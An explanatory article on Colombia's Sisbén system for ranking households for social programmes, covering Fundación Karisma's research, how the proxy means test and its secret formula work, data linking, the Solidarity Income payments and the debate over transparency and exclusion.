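# Carolina Botero and Fundación Karisma on Sisbén, the algorithm that sorts Colombians for social programmes

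## Carolina Botero, Karisma and how Sisbén classifies a household

The Colombian state uses Sisbén, short for the Spanish for "System for Identifying Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes", to rank households from poorest to richest. The agencies that run subsidised health insurance, cash transfers, housing aid and student grants use the ranking to decide who may receive help. The people ranked cannot see the formula that produces the ranking. The National Planning Department (DNP), which designs Sisbén and controls its database, treats the formula as reserved information, which a Colombian public body may lawfully withhold from people who ask for it.

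Fundación Karisma, a digital rights organisation in Bogotá that the lawyer Carolina Botero led for ten years, argues that this secrecy, together with wrong data that poor people struggle to correct, keeps some of them from help they should get. The DNP presents Sisbén as the way to direct social spending to those who truly need it. The debate continues, and on 3 December 2026 the El Espectador article *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026) reported Amnesty International's analysis of why two state benefits, Colombia Mayor and Renta Ciudadana, miss many eligible people, and how the algorithm contributes. By then the government had set out to replace Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry (RUI) over two years, starting on 1 July 2026, as *¿Adiós al Sisbén?* (García Blandón, 2026) reported.

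### Botero, Karisma and the authors of the research

Botero works on technology and human rights, and holds master's degrees in international law and in business and contract law, according to the Carnegie Endowment's short biography, *Carolina Botero*. Karisma began in 2003 as a family organisation whose mandate was education through technology. In a farewell letter in Fundación Karisma's annual report (2024), Botero calls herself one of the founders but gives most of the credit for creating it to her father, Héctor Botero. She took over from him as director in 2014 and turned the organisation towards digital rights.

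That turn had started earlier. Pilar Sáenz, a coordinator at Karisma, recalls in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 13* (2026) that free software activists opposing a bill to regulate the internet sought Botero out because she was the only lawyer they knew with an "open" perspective on the subject. At the time, three people did all of Karisma's advocacy. It now has four lines of work: access to culture and knowledge, civic participation, inclusion, and "autonomy and dignity". Sisbén therefore falls under the last, which covers algorithms and the exploitation of personal data.

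Botero stepped down as head of Karisma of her own accord. María Catalina Moreno and Juan Diego Castañeda became co-directors on 1 February 2024, according to a press release on Fundación Karisma's *Juan Diego Castañeda* page, and Botero stayed on for a time as their adviser. Older profiles that still list her as head of Karisma, such as Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Carolina Botero*, are out of date. She now also writes a column in El Espectador. *¿Quién puede gravar la economía digital?* (Botero Cabrera, 2026), her column from late November 2026, discusses the taxation of online shops such as Temu and Shein.

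Joan López Solano, rather than Botero, did most of the Sisbén research. López Solano is a historian with a master's degree in sociology and a researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and led Karisma's work on data systems in health and social protection for more than four years, according to the biographical note in López Solano's *Datos y dignidad*, a guide to the fair use of such data. The name varies between publications. López Solano wrote the first report, *Experimenting with poverty* (2020), under the name Lopez, and Castañeda coordinated it. Juan de Brigard coordinated a later set of legal recommendations. DisorLAB, a research group in the sociology programme of the Universidad del Rosario, wrote Fundación Karisma's *El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022).

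López and the other researchers produced the findings in these reports. Botero wrote none of the reports, but she directed Karisma while it built up the research. During her tenure, Fundación Karisma's *Tecnología y derechos humanos prioridades en el Plan Nacional de Desarrollo* (2022) asked the government to review the classification algorithm. In January 2024, her last month in charge, Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios al proyecto de decreto sobre el RUI* (2024) counted five published studies of Sisbén. Botero contributed by leading the organisation and through whatever she has written or said under her own name.

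### From the survey to the cutoff

*Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos* (Lopez-Solano, 2023) describes Sisbén as a system that combines a database of personal information on everyone in each household with an algorithm, a set of automatic rules that places the household in a group.

A household gets into the database through a survey. Surveyors canvass the areas where poor people have historically lived, and anyone they miss can ask the municipal Sisbén office for a free visit. The Alcaldía de Cúcuta, the government of a city on the Venezuelan border, set out the procedure in a leaflet for residents. An adult who lives in the home makes the request and shows an identity card. A surveyor then visits and records the answers, which one person gives under oath for the whole household. The form has 77 questions on housing and utilities, health and fertility,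 education, work and income, and the household's social and demographic background.

The municipality sends the completed survey to the DNP, which checks it, runs the formula and publishes the result. In the slide presentation *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales*, Pabón (2022), then the DNP's deputy director, promised publication within six days of receiving the data. Municipalities run the offices and employ the surveyors but have no say over the formula. Fundación Karisma (2025) says the DNP has total autonomy in decisions about Sisbén.

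Sisbén only classifies households. It pays no benefits and admits nobody to a programme. Each programme chooses which groups it will accept and may add its own conditions. Lopez-Solano counted at least 19 national programmes that used the classification in 2023, and departments and municipalities can also use it for theirs. When a family is told it does not qualify, the cause may be a wrong answer on the survey form, the weights in the formula, or the programme's cutoff. The municipality is responsible for collecting the answers, the DNP for setting the weights, and the programme for setting the cutoff.

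According to the Cúcuta leaflet, a person who disagrees with the classification should check the recorded answers at the municipal office and may ask for a new survey six months after the last result came out. If the new answers lead to the same group, there is no further way to change it. This procedure lets a household correct its data but not contest how the formula weighs them.

### Four versions and four groups

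The DNP has rebuilt Sisbén three times. The dates, scales and zones in the table come from Pabón. The information on what the first two versions measured comes from *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud* (2012), in which the economists Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina examine how well Sisbén picked out the people entitled to subsidised health insurance.

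| Version | Start | Result for the household | Geographic zones | What the formula estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisbén I | 1995 | Score from 0 to 100, divided into six levels | One for the whole country | Living standard, from utilities, durable goods, human capital and current income |
| Sisbén II | 2005 | Score from 0 to 100, divided into six levels | Two: urban and rural | Living standard, without current income |
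| Sisbén III | 2011 | Score from 0 to 100, with a cutoff for each programme | Three: 14 cities, other urban areas, rural areas | Living conditions |
| Sisbén IV | Approved 2016, in force March 2021 | Group A, B, C or D, with numbered subgroups | 64: urban and rural areas by department, plus Bogotá | Capacity to generate income, alongside living conditions |

The second version of Sisbén left out current income because it had caused problems. The fourth version brought income back, but as a value predicted from other traits. This was part of a redesign that the DNP hoped would keep people who were not poor from qualifying. A score from the third version has no equivalent letter in the fourth. The Cúcuta leaflet warns residents against converting one into the other, since the two versions measure different things.

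Group A covers extreme poverty and has five subgroups, from A1, the poorest, to A5. Group B, moderate poverty, has seven. Group C has 18, for households that are not poor but at risk of becoming so, and group D has 21, for those neither poor nor vulnerable. With 51 subgroups, a programme can set its eligibility cutoff within a group as well as between groups. In May 2022 the database held 30.1 million people: 9.6 million in A, 10.7 million in B, 7.5 million in C and 2.3 million in D. Two thirds of them counted as poor, but this share is a poor guide to the country as a whole, because the surveyors concentrated on poor areas and people who don't need help have little reason to ask for a survey.

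### How a proxy means test works, and how it goes wrong

Economists call this kind of instrument a proxy means test. A plain means test asks people what they earn, which they have reason to understate and which officials find hard to verify. A proxy means test estimates living standard or income from traits that are easier to observe, such as the house, the schooling of the adults and the size of the family. In its usual textbook form it is a weighted sum:

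ln(estimated income) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, x₁ to xₖ are the household's traits, b₁ to bₖ are their weights and b₀ is a constant. A household qualifies if its estimated income falls below a cutoff. Statisticians estimate the weights from a separate, smaller survey that records both income and traits. For Sisbén IV, the DNP used two years of data from the GEIH, Colombia's large household survey. Pabón also mentions machine learning methods, so the actual formula may be much more complicated than a weighted sum.

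Every number in this example is invented. A programme is meant for households with less than 300,000 pesos per person per month, and its cutoff on estimated income is the same figure. The formula starts with a constant of 12.2, adds 0.6 for a solidly built house and 0.05 for each year of schooling of the best-educated adult, and subtracts 0.15 for each child. Four households, each with two children, apply.

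| Household (invented) | Solid house | Years of schooling | Estimated income | True income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rojas | Yes | 5 | 344,600 | 200,000 |
| Díaz | No | 5 | 189,100 | 400,000 |
| Mora | Yes | 6 | 362,200 | 500,000 |
| Vega | No | 6 | 198,800 | 190,000 |

The Rojas family inherited a brick house and has since lost most of its earnings. Its sum is 12.2 + 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.30 = 12.75, which corresponds to about 344,600 pesos, so the family does not qualify for the programme. Without the 0.6 for brick walls, the estimate would be 189,100 pesos. The formula counts only walls, schooling and children, not an inheritance or a lost job. Good walls raise the estimate because most families that have them include someone who earns a decent wage.

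The Rojas case is an exclusion error because the programme leaves out a household it is meant to help. The Díaz case is an inclusion error because the family lives in a poor house but earns well from a trade, and receives a benefit that isn't meant for it. If the programme raises the cutoff to 370,000 pesos, the Rojas family gets in and no exclusion error remains, but the Mora family also gets in, which makes two inclusion errors. If the programme lowers the cutoff to 180,000 instead, both inclusion errors disappear, but the Vega family, which is poor and which the formula had placed correctly, is excluded along with the Rojas family.

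No cutoff can treat both the Rojas and the Díaz families correctly, because the formula ranks them in the wrong order. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires better data or a better formula. The DNP says it reduced both with Sisbén IV. According to Pabón's slides, the new model had the lowest exclusion and inclusion errors of the methods tested, and errors fell by more than 20 points, but the slides don't include error rates from before or after.

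### The case for targeting, and the record of the older versions

Economists argue for ranking households, rather than giving a benefit to everyone, because budgets are limited and money that goes to people who can pay their own way does not reach poor people. Bottia and colleagues cite a 1995 comparison by Grosh and Baker in which targeted programmes delivered 57% of their benefits to the poorest 40% of households, and universal ones 37%. They also list three drawbacks of targeting: the expense of running the selection, the stigma of having to present oneself as poor, and the incentive to continue appearing poor in official records. Some economists prefer to provide universal services and use targeting to help those who would otherwise not reach them.

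Colombia already had a cheaper way to target social programmes. It sorts dwellings into six *estratos*, or strata, by the appearance of the building and its surroundings, and uses them to subsidise utility bills. Bottia and colleagues calculated what would happen if subsidised health insurance went to people in the two lowest strata. About 17% of the people admitted would be ineligible under Sisbén II, and covering them would cost some 885 billion pesos a year, against perhaps 30 billion to keep Sisbén up to date. However, the calculation assumes that Sisbén's own levels are correct, so it measures how far the strata depart from Sisbén, not which system is better at identifying poor people.

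The economists judged the first two versions favourably on the whole. Only people in levels 1 and 2 were supposed to receive the subsidised insurance, but under Sisbén I they made up fewer than 40% of those insured nationally. Under Sisbén II, they made up more than 75% in Bogotá. The economists saw this as a large improvement, and part of the difference probably was, but they were comparing a national figure with one for Bogotá, where the state can survey people more easily.

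Sisbén I had deteriorated because national authorities did not monitor its quality or pay for a new round of surveys. Families that had become poorer asked for a revision, but those that had become richer did not, so the population in the database appeared to grow steadily poorer.

The most original part of the study is its test for false answers. The economists matched people in Bogotá who had answered both the Sisbén survey and a general quality-of-life survey in 2003, and compared their answers. The general survey had no bearing on benefits. They concluded that about 17% of the households with subsidised insurance had qualified by distorting their answers, and that better-off households gained most from doing so. Some of the differences may be honest, since circumstances change and relatives remember things differently. The figure also covers only Bogotá and a version of Sisbén that the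 DNP has since replaced twice, so it is not an estimate of fraud today.

Local politicians had used the early system for their own purposes. A policy note from the Universidad de los Andes describes jumps in the number of interviews around the elections of 1994 and 1997, when some people believed that the interview alone made them potential beneficiaries. After 1997 the algorithm became public, and the manipulation took a different form. That episode matters for the later dispute over secrecy, as does Bottia and colleagues' observation that none of the households they studied knew the formula, though all could tell which answers would make them look poorer.

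## 2016 to 2021: predicted income, linked databases and pandemic payments

The DNP, the department that ran Sisbén III, criticised that version and set out its reasons for a fourth in CONPES policy document 3877, *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016). CONPES is the council of president and ministers that approves Colombia's economic and social policy.

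### The government's case against Sisbén III

Sisbén III scored living standards, but most of the programmes that used it aimed to help people who were short of money. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of people in the database who scored below 50, the range that covered most potential beneficiaries, rose from 70% to 78%. National income poverty fell from 34% to 28% over the same years.

To estimate the errors, the DNP applied the Sisbén III formula to households in a national quality-of-life survey and compared their scores with their actual poverty. When the DNP measured poverty by income, the inclusion error rose from about 47% at the start of the decade to 49.9% in 2015, and the exclusion error rose from about 20% to 28.5%. The exclusion error stayed near 17% when the DNP used multidimensional poverty, which counts deprivations in areas such as schooling, health and housing.

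CONPES does not explain what each percentage is a share of. The test also used a score of 50, while four of the main anti-poverty programmes had cutoffs of 30 or lower, as López points out in *Experimenting with poverty*. The figures do show that dishonest applicants were not the only cause of error. The DNP took the answers from a survey that did not affect benefits, so people had little reason to lie, and the formula still misplaced many of them.

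CONPES blamed the weights, which the DNP had derived from the 2005 census and never updated. Eight variables made up half the score. In one example, a family of four with 260,000 pesos per person and a couple with 570,000 received the same score. Identical households in Bogotá and Pasto, a city in the south, also scored the same, although about 11% of people were income-poor in Bogotá and 34% in Pasto.

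The data were also poor. For 74% of the people registered, the information dated from 2009 to 2011. The DNP suspected manipulation because one category of housing made up 43% of homes in rural Sisbén records but at most 7% in the general survey. Some gap is natural, since Sisbén surveyors concentrate on poor areas, but this one is very large. Municipal offices could also calculate a provisional score before the DNP certified it, so staff and residents could find out which changes lowered the score.

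Other causes were more innocent. Publishing a score after a new survey took three months on average, and up to nine in some municipalities. People in focus groups said they feared losing benefits if they reported a better job or new household goods. The questionnaire was designed for people with a fixed home, so it left out those who lived on the street.

### Predicting what a household can earn

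The DNP's answer was to estimate income by quantile regression, a statistical method that predicts a chosen point in a distribution instead of its average. Suppose that three households have the same house and schooling but earn 200,000, 300,000 and 700,000 pesos per person. (The figures are invented.) Their average is 400,000, which the one high earner pulls upwards, while their median is 300,000. A quantile regression set at the median would aim for the second figure. In simplified notation, the published model is:

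ln(yᵢ) = xᵢβ_τ + u_τᵢ, with Q_τ(ln yᵢ | xᵢ) = xᵢβ_τ

Here yᵢ is the income per person of household i, and xᵢ is its traits, covering demography, work, housing, possessions and health. The weights are β_τ, and u_τᵢ is the part the traits don't explain. Q_τ is the chosen point in the distribution, so τ = 0.5 means the median. A lower τ produces lower estimates and puts more households under a fixed income line.

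The DNP estimated the weights from the 2015 round of the GEIH household survey. It chose quantile regression because the results came closest to the survey's income distribution and poverty rates. It planned a separate model for each geographic zone. According to the Alcaldía de Cúcuta, the final classification also accounts for regional differences in purchasing power.

CONPES disclosed the method and the types of variable, but not the value of τ, the full list of variables or the weights, so nobody outside the DNP could use the document to work out a family's result. The document is also not a reliable description of the formula now in use. The 2016 plan was to divide each zone's population into 100 groups of equal size, but the DNP later replaced these with groups A to D, and Pabón gave a different account of the data and methods in 2022.

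The new questionnaire includes detailed questions about earnings, but the answers do not replace the model's estimate. CONPES acknowledged that any such estimate would produce inclusion and exclusion errors, and told programmes to use additional indicators when choosing beneficiaries.

### *Experimenting with poverty*

López's 2020 report for Karisma treats the redesign as a change in how the state uses poor people's data. It draws on academic work, policy documents, contracts, training materials, press coverage, public statistics and the state's replies to information requests. These sources are good evidence of what officials planned and signed, but weaker evidence of what happened to people afterwards, because López did not interview households about their classification.

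López argues that Sisbén moved from measuring how people live to predicting what they might earn, and that the DNP made this change to reduce the number of people who could claim benefits. The first claim is broadly right about the change from Sisbén III to Sisbén IV, but the first Sisbén had also tried to approximate income, so prediction was not new. López also describes the result as the probability that a person has a certain income, but the published equation estimates an amount of income.

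The motive is harder to establish. CONPES was clearly worried about people who received help they did not need, but it also reported a rising exclusion error and said it wanted to reduce both problems. A formula that takes income into account can admit a family with good walls and no money, like the invented Rojas household, if the family's other traits indicate a low income.

López also expected the database to grow, citing a plan to reach 40.5 million people. It held 35.8 million in September 2016 but only 30.1 million in May 2022.

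For the first of the two data projects, the DNP signed an agreement in August 2018 with Experian, the multinational that owns the Colombian credit bureau Datacrédito. Experian would give the DNP access to Quanto, which estimates people's income, and to financial records covering loans, arrears, credit cards and mobile phone contracts. The DNP wanted to check Sisbén answers against this data. In return, Experian would receive "non-confidential information" to develop services that banks could use to lend to people on low incomes.

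López infers from this exchange that Sisbén data would help Experian build credit-risk profiles of poor people. That concern is reasonable because the agreement describes the DNP as both a user and a source of information, but the agreement does not show that Experian received identifiable household records or built such profiles. The risk from the DNP's use of Experian's data is clearer. Experian accepted no liability for the quality of its data, and Quanto's figure is an estimate from a commercial model, so the DNP could doubt a truthful answer that differed from it.

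The second project began in early 2019, when iNNpulsa Colombia, a publicly funded trust that promotes business, invited companies to build a model for detecting fraud in Sisbén. The chosen company would work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), receive data from Sisbén, schools, universities and cash-transfer programmes, and look for behaviour that marked people as "prone" to fraud. The contract was also meant to strengthen Colombia's data industry.

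López's conclusion that the contract ignored the aim of protecting people goes too far, because two of the four questions put to bidders were which beneficiaries might move out of poverty and which combinations of programmes would help them most. The terms of reference do support the narrower complaint that the state was offering poor people's data as material for a business project. They set out what a winning bidder would have to do, but do not show that a company ever ran the model.

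López bases the legal argument on two principles of Colombia's data protection law. The purpose principle ties the use of personal data to the reason for collecting them, and the principle of restricted circulation limits who may receive them. Households answer the Sisbén survey to seek social benefits, so López argues that using their answers for private profit or to develop the data industry breaks both principles. López also argues that consent does not solve the problem, because anyone who refuses to supply all the information cannot register.

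This argument is strongest against the commercial uses. The DNP could reasonably say that checking answers and detecting fraud are part of running Sisbén, and López cites no ruling by a court or regulator against either project. *Habeas Data, Habemus Algorithms* (Chenou and Rodríguez Valenzuela, 2021) goes further and argues that the unregulated use of such systems violates both *habeas data*, the right to know and correct the information others hold about you, and the right of access to information. The peer-reviewed article relies partly on CONPES 3877 and Karisma's documents, so it adds more legal analysis than independent evidence.

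### From a mismatch to a lost benefit

The Experian agreement was part of a wider plan to check Sisbén against at least 34 public and private databases. The table shows examples from a list that the DNP gave López.

| Information on the Sisbén form | Records for checking it |
|---|---|
| Identity, age and family ties | National Civil Registry |
| Health insurance, illness and pregnancy | Health-system enrolment and treatment records |
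| Schooling | School, university and training enrolment |
| Work and earnings | Social security contributions, tax records, chambers of commerce, Datacrédito |
| Debts and household spending | Utilities regulator, tax authority, Datacrédito |
| Benefits already received | Lists kept by the social programmes |

The Social Household Register builds on this kind of matching by combining Sisbén data with other state records. When López wrote about it, the register was still a project in the national development plan for 2018 to 2022. The government wanted it to cover benefits such as public education and subsidies for utility bills, which did not yet depend on an individual classification. López warned that more of a person's social rights would then depend on the same profile.

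Decree 441 of 2017 sets out what happens when Sisbén and another record disagree. The DNP marks the person's record as "under verification" and informs the municipality, which is supposed to tell the person. The municipality then either removes the record or requests a new interview, which may change the classification. If it removes the record, the programmes learn of this within six months of the DNP's notice and withdraw the benefits. Deaths, court orders and duplicate records lead to removal from the database.

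There are nine grounds for verification, including an unreported change of address, income above the DNP's limit, and any other inconsistency the DNP identifies, which gives officials wide discretion. A correction can affect the rest of the household. In one case CONPES describes, removing a woman who had died more than a year earlier would have raised her family's score from 4.9 to 6.3.

The DNP told López that it had marked 653,000 cases because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. That was less than 2% of the people in the 2016 database, and a mark meant only that fraud was suspected. But a public campaign about "gate-crashers" presented the results as a success against cheats. López concluded that social policy had begun to "look for liars" instead of the poor. The campaign and the warnings on the survey form support that criticism, though CONPES had also planned faster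 updates and a separate form for homeless people.

### Solidarity Income

The pandemic gave the government a reason to use linked databases to find new recipients. In April 2020 it began paying Solidarity Income, at first 160,000 pesos (43 US dollars) a month, to poor and vulnerable households that received no other cash support from the state. A 2021 evaluation, *Impactos del programa Ingreso Solidario frente a la crisis del COVID 19*, counted 3,084,987 households that had received at least one payment by April 2021.

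Recipients did not have to apply. The DNP built a Master Database from the records of Sisbén III and the still incomplete Sisbén IV, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impactos del Programa Ingreso Solidario ante la crisis del COVID-19 en Colombia*. It then compared this database with the recipient lists of existing programmes, including Familias en Acción, Jóvenes en Acción and Colombia Mayor, to find households without support, and ran further checks against other registers. Under Decree 518 of 2020, the DNP set the final list by administrative act, according to Sur's *La renta basica y el decreto 518 del 2020*. Many recipients got the money directly in their bank accounts.

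*Chosen by a Secret Algorithm* adds that the government had agreements to access data from Experian and another credit bureau, TransUnion. It is an account of a public conversation with López in November 2021, written by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. Its title simplifies how recipients were selected, because the new income formula was probably not used to choose all of them. Sisbén IV had not yet come into force when payments began, and the Master Database included people surveyed under the older version.

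The errors came to light when the government let people enter an identity number on a website to see whether they qualified. Users found entries that looked wrong and shared them. Barreneche, Lombana-Bermúdez and Ramos-Martín (2021) call this a spontaneous citizen audit in *Datificación en contextos de corrupción*. Many users suspected corruption. López wrote in a 2020 article on the programme that some of the identity cards on the list had expired or did not exist. The DNP took the database down and sent it to the National Civil Registry, which found nearly 17,000 records with inconsistencies.

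The DNP replied that these errors did not matter, since banks verified a recipient's identity before paying. This is a fair defence against false identities, which a bank can refuse to pay. The 17,000 records would also be under 1% of a list of three million. But banks do not check whether a real account holder is poor. López reports that when people said they were on the list and did not need the money, the DNP answered that there were "no mistakes".

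The government's better arguments for the programme were its speed and coverage. It reached millions of households within weeks, during a lockdown when ordinary surveys and applications would have taken months. Though its account is critical, CHRGJ calls the programme very effective in some ways and notes that payments came without conditions. López's claim that the government was building a system to find "the fewest possible beneficiaries" is hard to reconcile with a programme that added three million households.

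López's stronger objection is that the people left out had taken no part in the selection and would find it hard to learn why a database had excluded them or to have the data corrected. In the 2021 conversation, López added that recipients saw the payment as a lucky gift rather than something they were entitled to, and that officials had used data to avoid a political discussion about who should receive help. Congress did put a debate on Solidarity Income and other programmes on its agenda for 3 September 2020 and summoned the DNP's director (Gaceta del Congreso, 2020), but by then the DNP had been choosing recipients for five months.

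The 17,000 inconsistent records do not show how many eligible households the DNP missed. López wrote that "we will never know" how many people the cross-checks unfairly excluded. A survey of households outside the programme could have produced an estimate, but the website could not, because it only showed people whether they were on the list.

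## 2022 to 2025: exclusion, the secret formula and the officials' replies

When Sisbén IV came into force in 2021, the DNP had surveyed only about 70% of the people registered under the previous version. Many of the interviews were from 2019, before the pandemic cut incomes, so some households were placed in a group that no longer matched their circumstances. Óscar Javier Maldonado Castañeda and Laura Daniela Gómez of the research group DisorLAB studied how people discussed the new groups online, and Fundación Karisma published their report.

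### What people asked on Facebook

The researchers searched Twitter for the word "Sisbén" over 60 days in September and October 2021 and found fewer than 500 interactions. Public bodies announced programmes there, while other users used the word as an insult meaning "poor". The people who depended on the system were on Facebook, where the researchers read 26 groups by hand because the platform restricts automated collection. One group had 421,500 followers. The researchers also downloaded 950 comments on a YouTube video about the new classification and mapped which words occurred together.

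Small-scale influencers, not government bodies, ran the groups. They explained benefits in everyday language and made money from the audience. Some groups also carried dubious job offers and false news.

Many users did not know where to ask for a survey or which papers to bring, and others had waited for a surveyor who never came. A mother in Zipaquirá, a town near Bogotá, wrote that her disabled son had disappeared from the household's record and that her score had risen without explanation. She had lived there for about eight years without a survey. Another user, in group B5, asked whether adding an aunt in C9 to the household would push the whole family into a higher group, a question nobody outside the DNP could have answered reliably.

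Users also advised one another on what to tell the surveyor. Most of the advice was to report low income and high spending, although one user said to understate rent and food bills. Another recommended claiming to have no job, fridge or washing machine. The researchers concluded that the DNP's distrust encourages people to lie more. The posts show people recommending lies, but not how many followed the advice or whether lying had become more common.

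The study is better evidence of the kinds of problems people had than of how common those problems were. People who are content with their group have little reason to join a forum about it. The researchers could not check the stories, did not count how many posts raised each complaint, and left out WhatsApp, partly for ethical reasons.

### Getting a survey and correcting a record

Lopez-Solano traces some of these problems to the way the state pays for surveys. The national government helped fund the first round for Sisbén IV, but municipalities must pay for the updates people request later. After the pandemic, many households needed updates at the same time, and local offices lacked the money and staff to do them. The rule that a household must wait six months between update surveys made this worse, because a family can lose its income in a week.

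The DNP's operating manual for Sisbén IV lists frequent requests as a reason to put a record "under verification". It also proposes checking for repeated changes of address, the number of people in a dwelling, and answers that differ markedly from those of nearby homes. Poor families often move or share a home with relatives, so these signs may indicate hardship as easily as fraud.

When the DNP finds a mismatch with another database, the person has six months to resolve it. The manual allows three months to object to an automatic update. Lopez-Solano considers both periods too short for people in remote areas, where the notice may take months to arrive. The person may also have to persuade another agency to correct its records, and the manual provides no appeal if that agency refuses.

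Lopez-Solano wants the state to prove that an answer is false and to keep the old classification in place until it has done so. The Constitutional Court gave this some support in ruling T-192 of 2019, which Lopez-Solano quotes. The court said that inconsistencies are not enough to show that an applicant lied. The drawback is that some ineligible households would keep their benefits while officials investigated, but under the current arrangement households bear the consequences of the state's mistakes.

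The government had considered much harsher penalties. A 2021 tax bill would have excluded households from Solidarity Income for ten years if they gave false information, according to López Solano. The government withdrew the bill after mass protests, and the law Congress later passed left sanctions to a committee of ministries, the DNP and the presidency.

*Datos y dignidad*, the guide in which López Solano describes this episode, also draws on a focus group in Soledad, a municipality on the Caribbean coast. Residents had contacted Karisma within days of the launch of Sisbén IV. Some had moved to a higher group without understanding why, some were waiting for the DNP to verify their data, and some said they could not get health care. The DNP's standard reply to complaints on social media was that people could dispute the information on record but not the classification.

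The DNP's website showed a person's name, identity number and municipality, the dates of the last survey and update, the group, and whether the record was valid. It left out the answers about housing, work and schooling that had determined the group. López Solano's conclusion that people had no access to the data they were supposed to correct is too sweeping, since the Cúcuta leaflet tells residents to check their answers at the municipal office. But that option may not help someone who lives hours from the office or cannot get an appointment.

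### Five requirements

López Solano drew on Constitutional Court rulings and international human rights standards to turn these complaints into five requirements for any data system that decides who gets social benefits.

| Requirement | Problem in Sisbén, according to López Solano | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | People cannot get a survey when their circumstances change | Free local surveys, available at any time |
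| Non-discrimination | The formula misses hardship other than low income, and officials treat mismatches as signs of fraud | Recognition of illness, disability and other disadvantages, with no presumption of guilt |
| Transparency | The definitions and rules are secret | Public methods, and officials who can explain a result |
| Accountability | The DNP and the municipalities each deny responsibility for errors | Rules set by Congress, independent oversight and accessible complaints |
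| Participation | A small group of officials and experts designed the system | A say for poor people in the basic decisions |

The second requirement addresses a problem that better data cannot solve. In ruling T-177 of 1999, the Constitutional Court considered the case of a person with HIV in Cali. The judges wrote that officials could have repeated the survey a thousand times and the result would not have changed as the person went from carrying the virus to dying of AIDS, because the formula was not designed to detect illness. In such cases the Court has ordered a new survey or changed the classification directly. The 1999 ruling concerned the first Sisbén. The current form asks about health, but because the weights are secret, outsiders cannot find out how much a serious illness now counts.

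Much of the guide depends on the value judgement that excluding a poor household is worse than paying one that is not poor. López Solano regards such exclusion as a violation of social rights. A government that accepts this judgement would set higher cutoffs and pay more households that are not poor, as in the invented example where admitting the Rojas family also admits the Mora family. López Solano acknowledges that a register open to everyone at all times would cost a lot, but does not estimate how much.

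### What the DNP disclosed and what it withheld

Karisma's researchers sent the DNP a series of information requests. The earliest reply that López Solano cites, from April 2019, lists the institutions behind the design of Sisbén IV, which began in 2014: the DNP, the World Bank and the UN's economic commission for Latin America, along with two Colombian experts. Karisma also obtained the agreement with Experian in 2019, and in November 2020 the DNP disclosed the roughly three dozen outside databases it could use.

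The DNP refused to release the formula, arguing in an October 2019 reply that disclosure would threaten the country's "macroeconomic stability" because people would lower their scores and more of them could then apply for social programmes. By the end of 2020, Karisma knew who had designed the system and which databases fed into it, but not how it turned a family's answers into a group.

The DNP based its position on a study it published in 2003, which argued that fraud had increased after the formula became public in 1997. Lopez-Solano replies that the study offers no proof. The study blames municipal authorities who wanted political gain and refers to experience in other countries without citing any. It also recommends adding decoy questions to the survey so that people cannot tell which answers count.

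These criticisms of the 2003 study are fair, but they do not refute the case for secrecy. The policy note from the Universidad de los Andes gives a separate reason for concern, because manipulation changed form once the algorithm was public. But the number of interviews had jumped around earlier elections, which shows that secrecy had not kept politics out of the system.

Under the invented formula from the first section, the Mora family has an estimated income of 362,200 pesos, above the cutoff of 300,000. An official who knows the weights can work out that recording two years of schooling instead of six lowers the estimate to about 296,600, just under the cutoff. Without the weights, the official has to guess which answer to change and by how much. The contradictory advice on Facebook suggests that secrecy does make cheating harder.

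Keeping the formula secret does not prevent cheating, however. The households in Bogotá that, according to Bottia and colleagues, distorted their answers did not know the formula. The DNP can also now check answers about schooling, employment and benefits against other records, whether or not the formula is public. Secrecy therefore matters most for answers that no database can confirm, such as what a home's walls are made of.

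The claim about macroeconomic stability is weaker than the claim about fraud. If scores fell across the country, a programme with a fixed budget could lower its cutoff to keep total spending the same, but honest families near the cutoff would lose their places to dishonest ones. Spending could still rise in programmes that must accept everyone who qualifies, such as subsidised health insurance. The more likely harm is that money would go to the wrong people, which is a good reason to protect the weights but a different one from the DNP's.

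None of this justifies keeping the formula from an independent auditor. An auditor bound by confidentiality could apply it to households in a national survey and publish the error rates by region, disability or type of work without revealing the formula's weights. The DNP did something similar in 2016, when it tested Sisbén III and published its failings. Each additional person who saw the formula would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but DNP staff already have access to it.

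Explaining a result to the person concerned is harder. Suppose that the DNP told every household its exact estimated income. The invented Rojas and Díaz families both have five years of schooling and two children, and differ only in their walls. By comparing their estimates of 344,600 and 189,100 pesos, they could calculate the weight for a solid house:

ln(344,600 ÷ 189,100) ≈ 0.6

Members of a large Facebook group could work out many of the weights in this way, though a more complicated formula would be harder to reconstruct. The DNP could avoid most of this risk by showing people their recorded answers and the main factors that raised or lowered their group, but not the exact estimate or the weights. The risk of fraud does not justify hiding people's own answers from them, and the mother in Zipaquirá would have seen from those answers that her son was missing from the record.

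### The Constitutional Court and the UN Rapporteur

In 2024 Karisma and Privacy International, a British campaign group, made a joint submission to Olivier De Schutter, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, before a visit to Colombia. They argued that Sisbén is "exclusionary by design", that people cannot count on getting a survey or a correction, and that they have no adequate way to challenge a classification. They asked for an algorithm open to independent audit, clear ways to correct data, a right to object to automated decisions, and protection against data being shared without consent.

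They supported the third criticism with Constitutional Court ruling T-231 of 2001. According to Privacy International's summary, the Court found that Sisbén lacked adequate means for people to challenge their classification. The ruling is about the first version of Sisbén and predates the procedures the DNP introduced in 2017, so it is not direct evidence about Sisbén IV. The criticism still applies in part, because households cannot contest the weights.

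De Schutter visited Colombia from 26 August to 4 September 2024 and spoke with more than 150 people living in poverty. *End of mission statement* (De Schutter, 2024) called Sisbén's targeting "far from perfect". People in remote rural areas were missing from the database, and the DNP provided surveys and information only in Spanish, which some Indigenous people do not speak as their first language. In areas controlled by armed groups, municipal staff might be unable to register anyone. De Schutter also heard many accounts of prejudice against people who rely on their classification. This testimony from a ten-day visit does not measure exclusion, but it adds language and armed conflict to the barriers Karisma's researchers had described.

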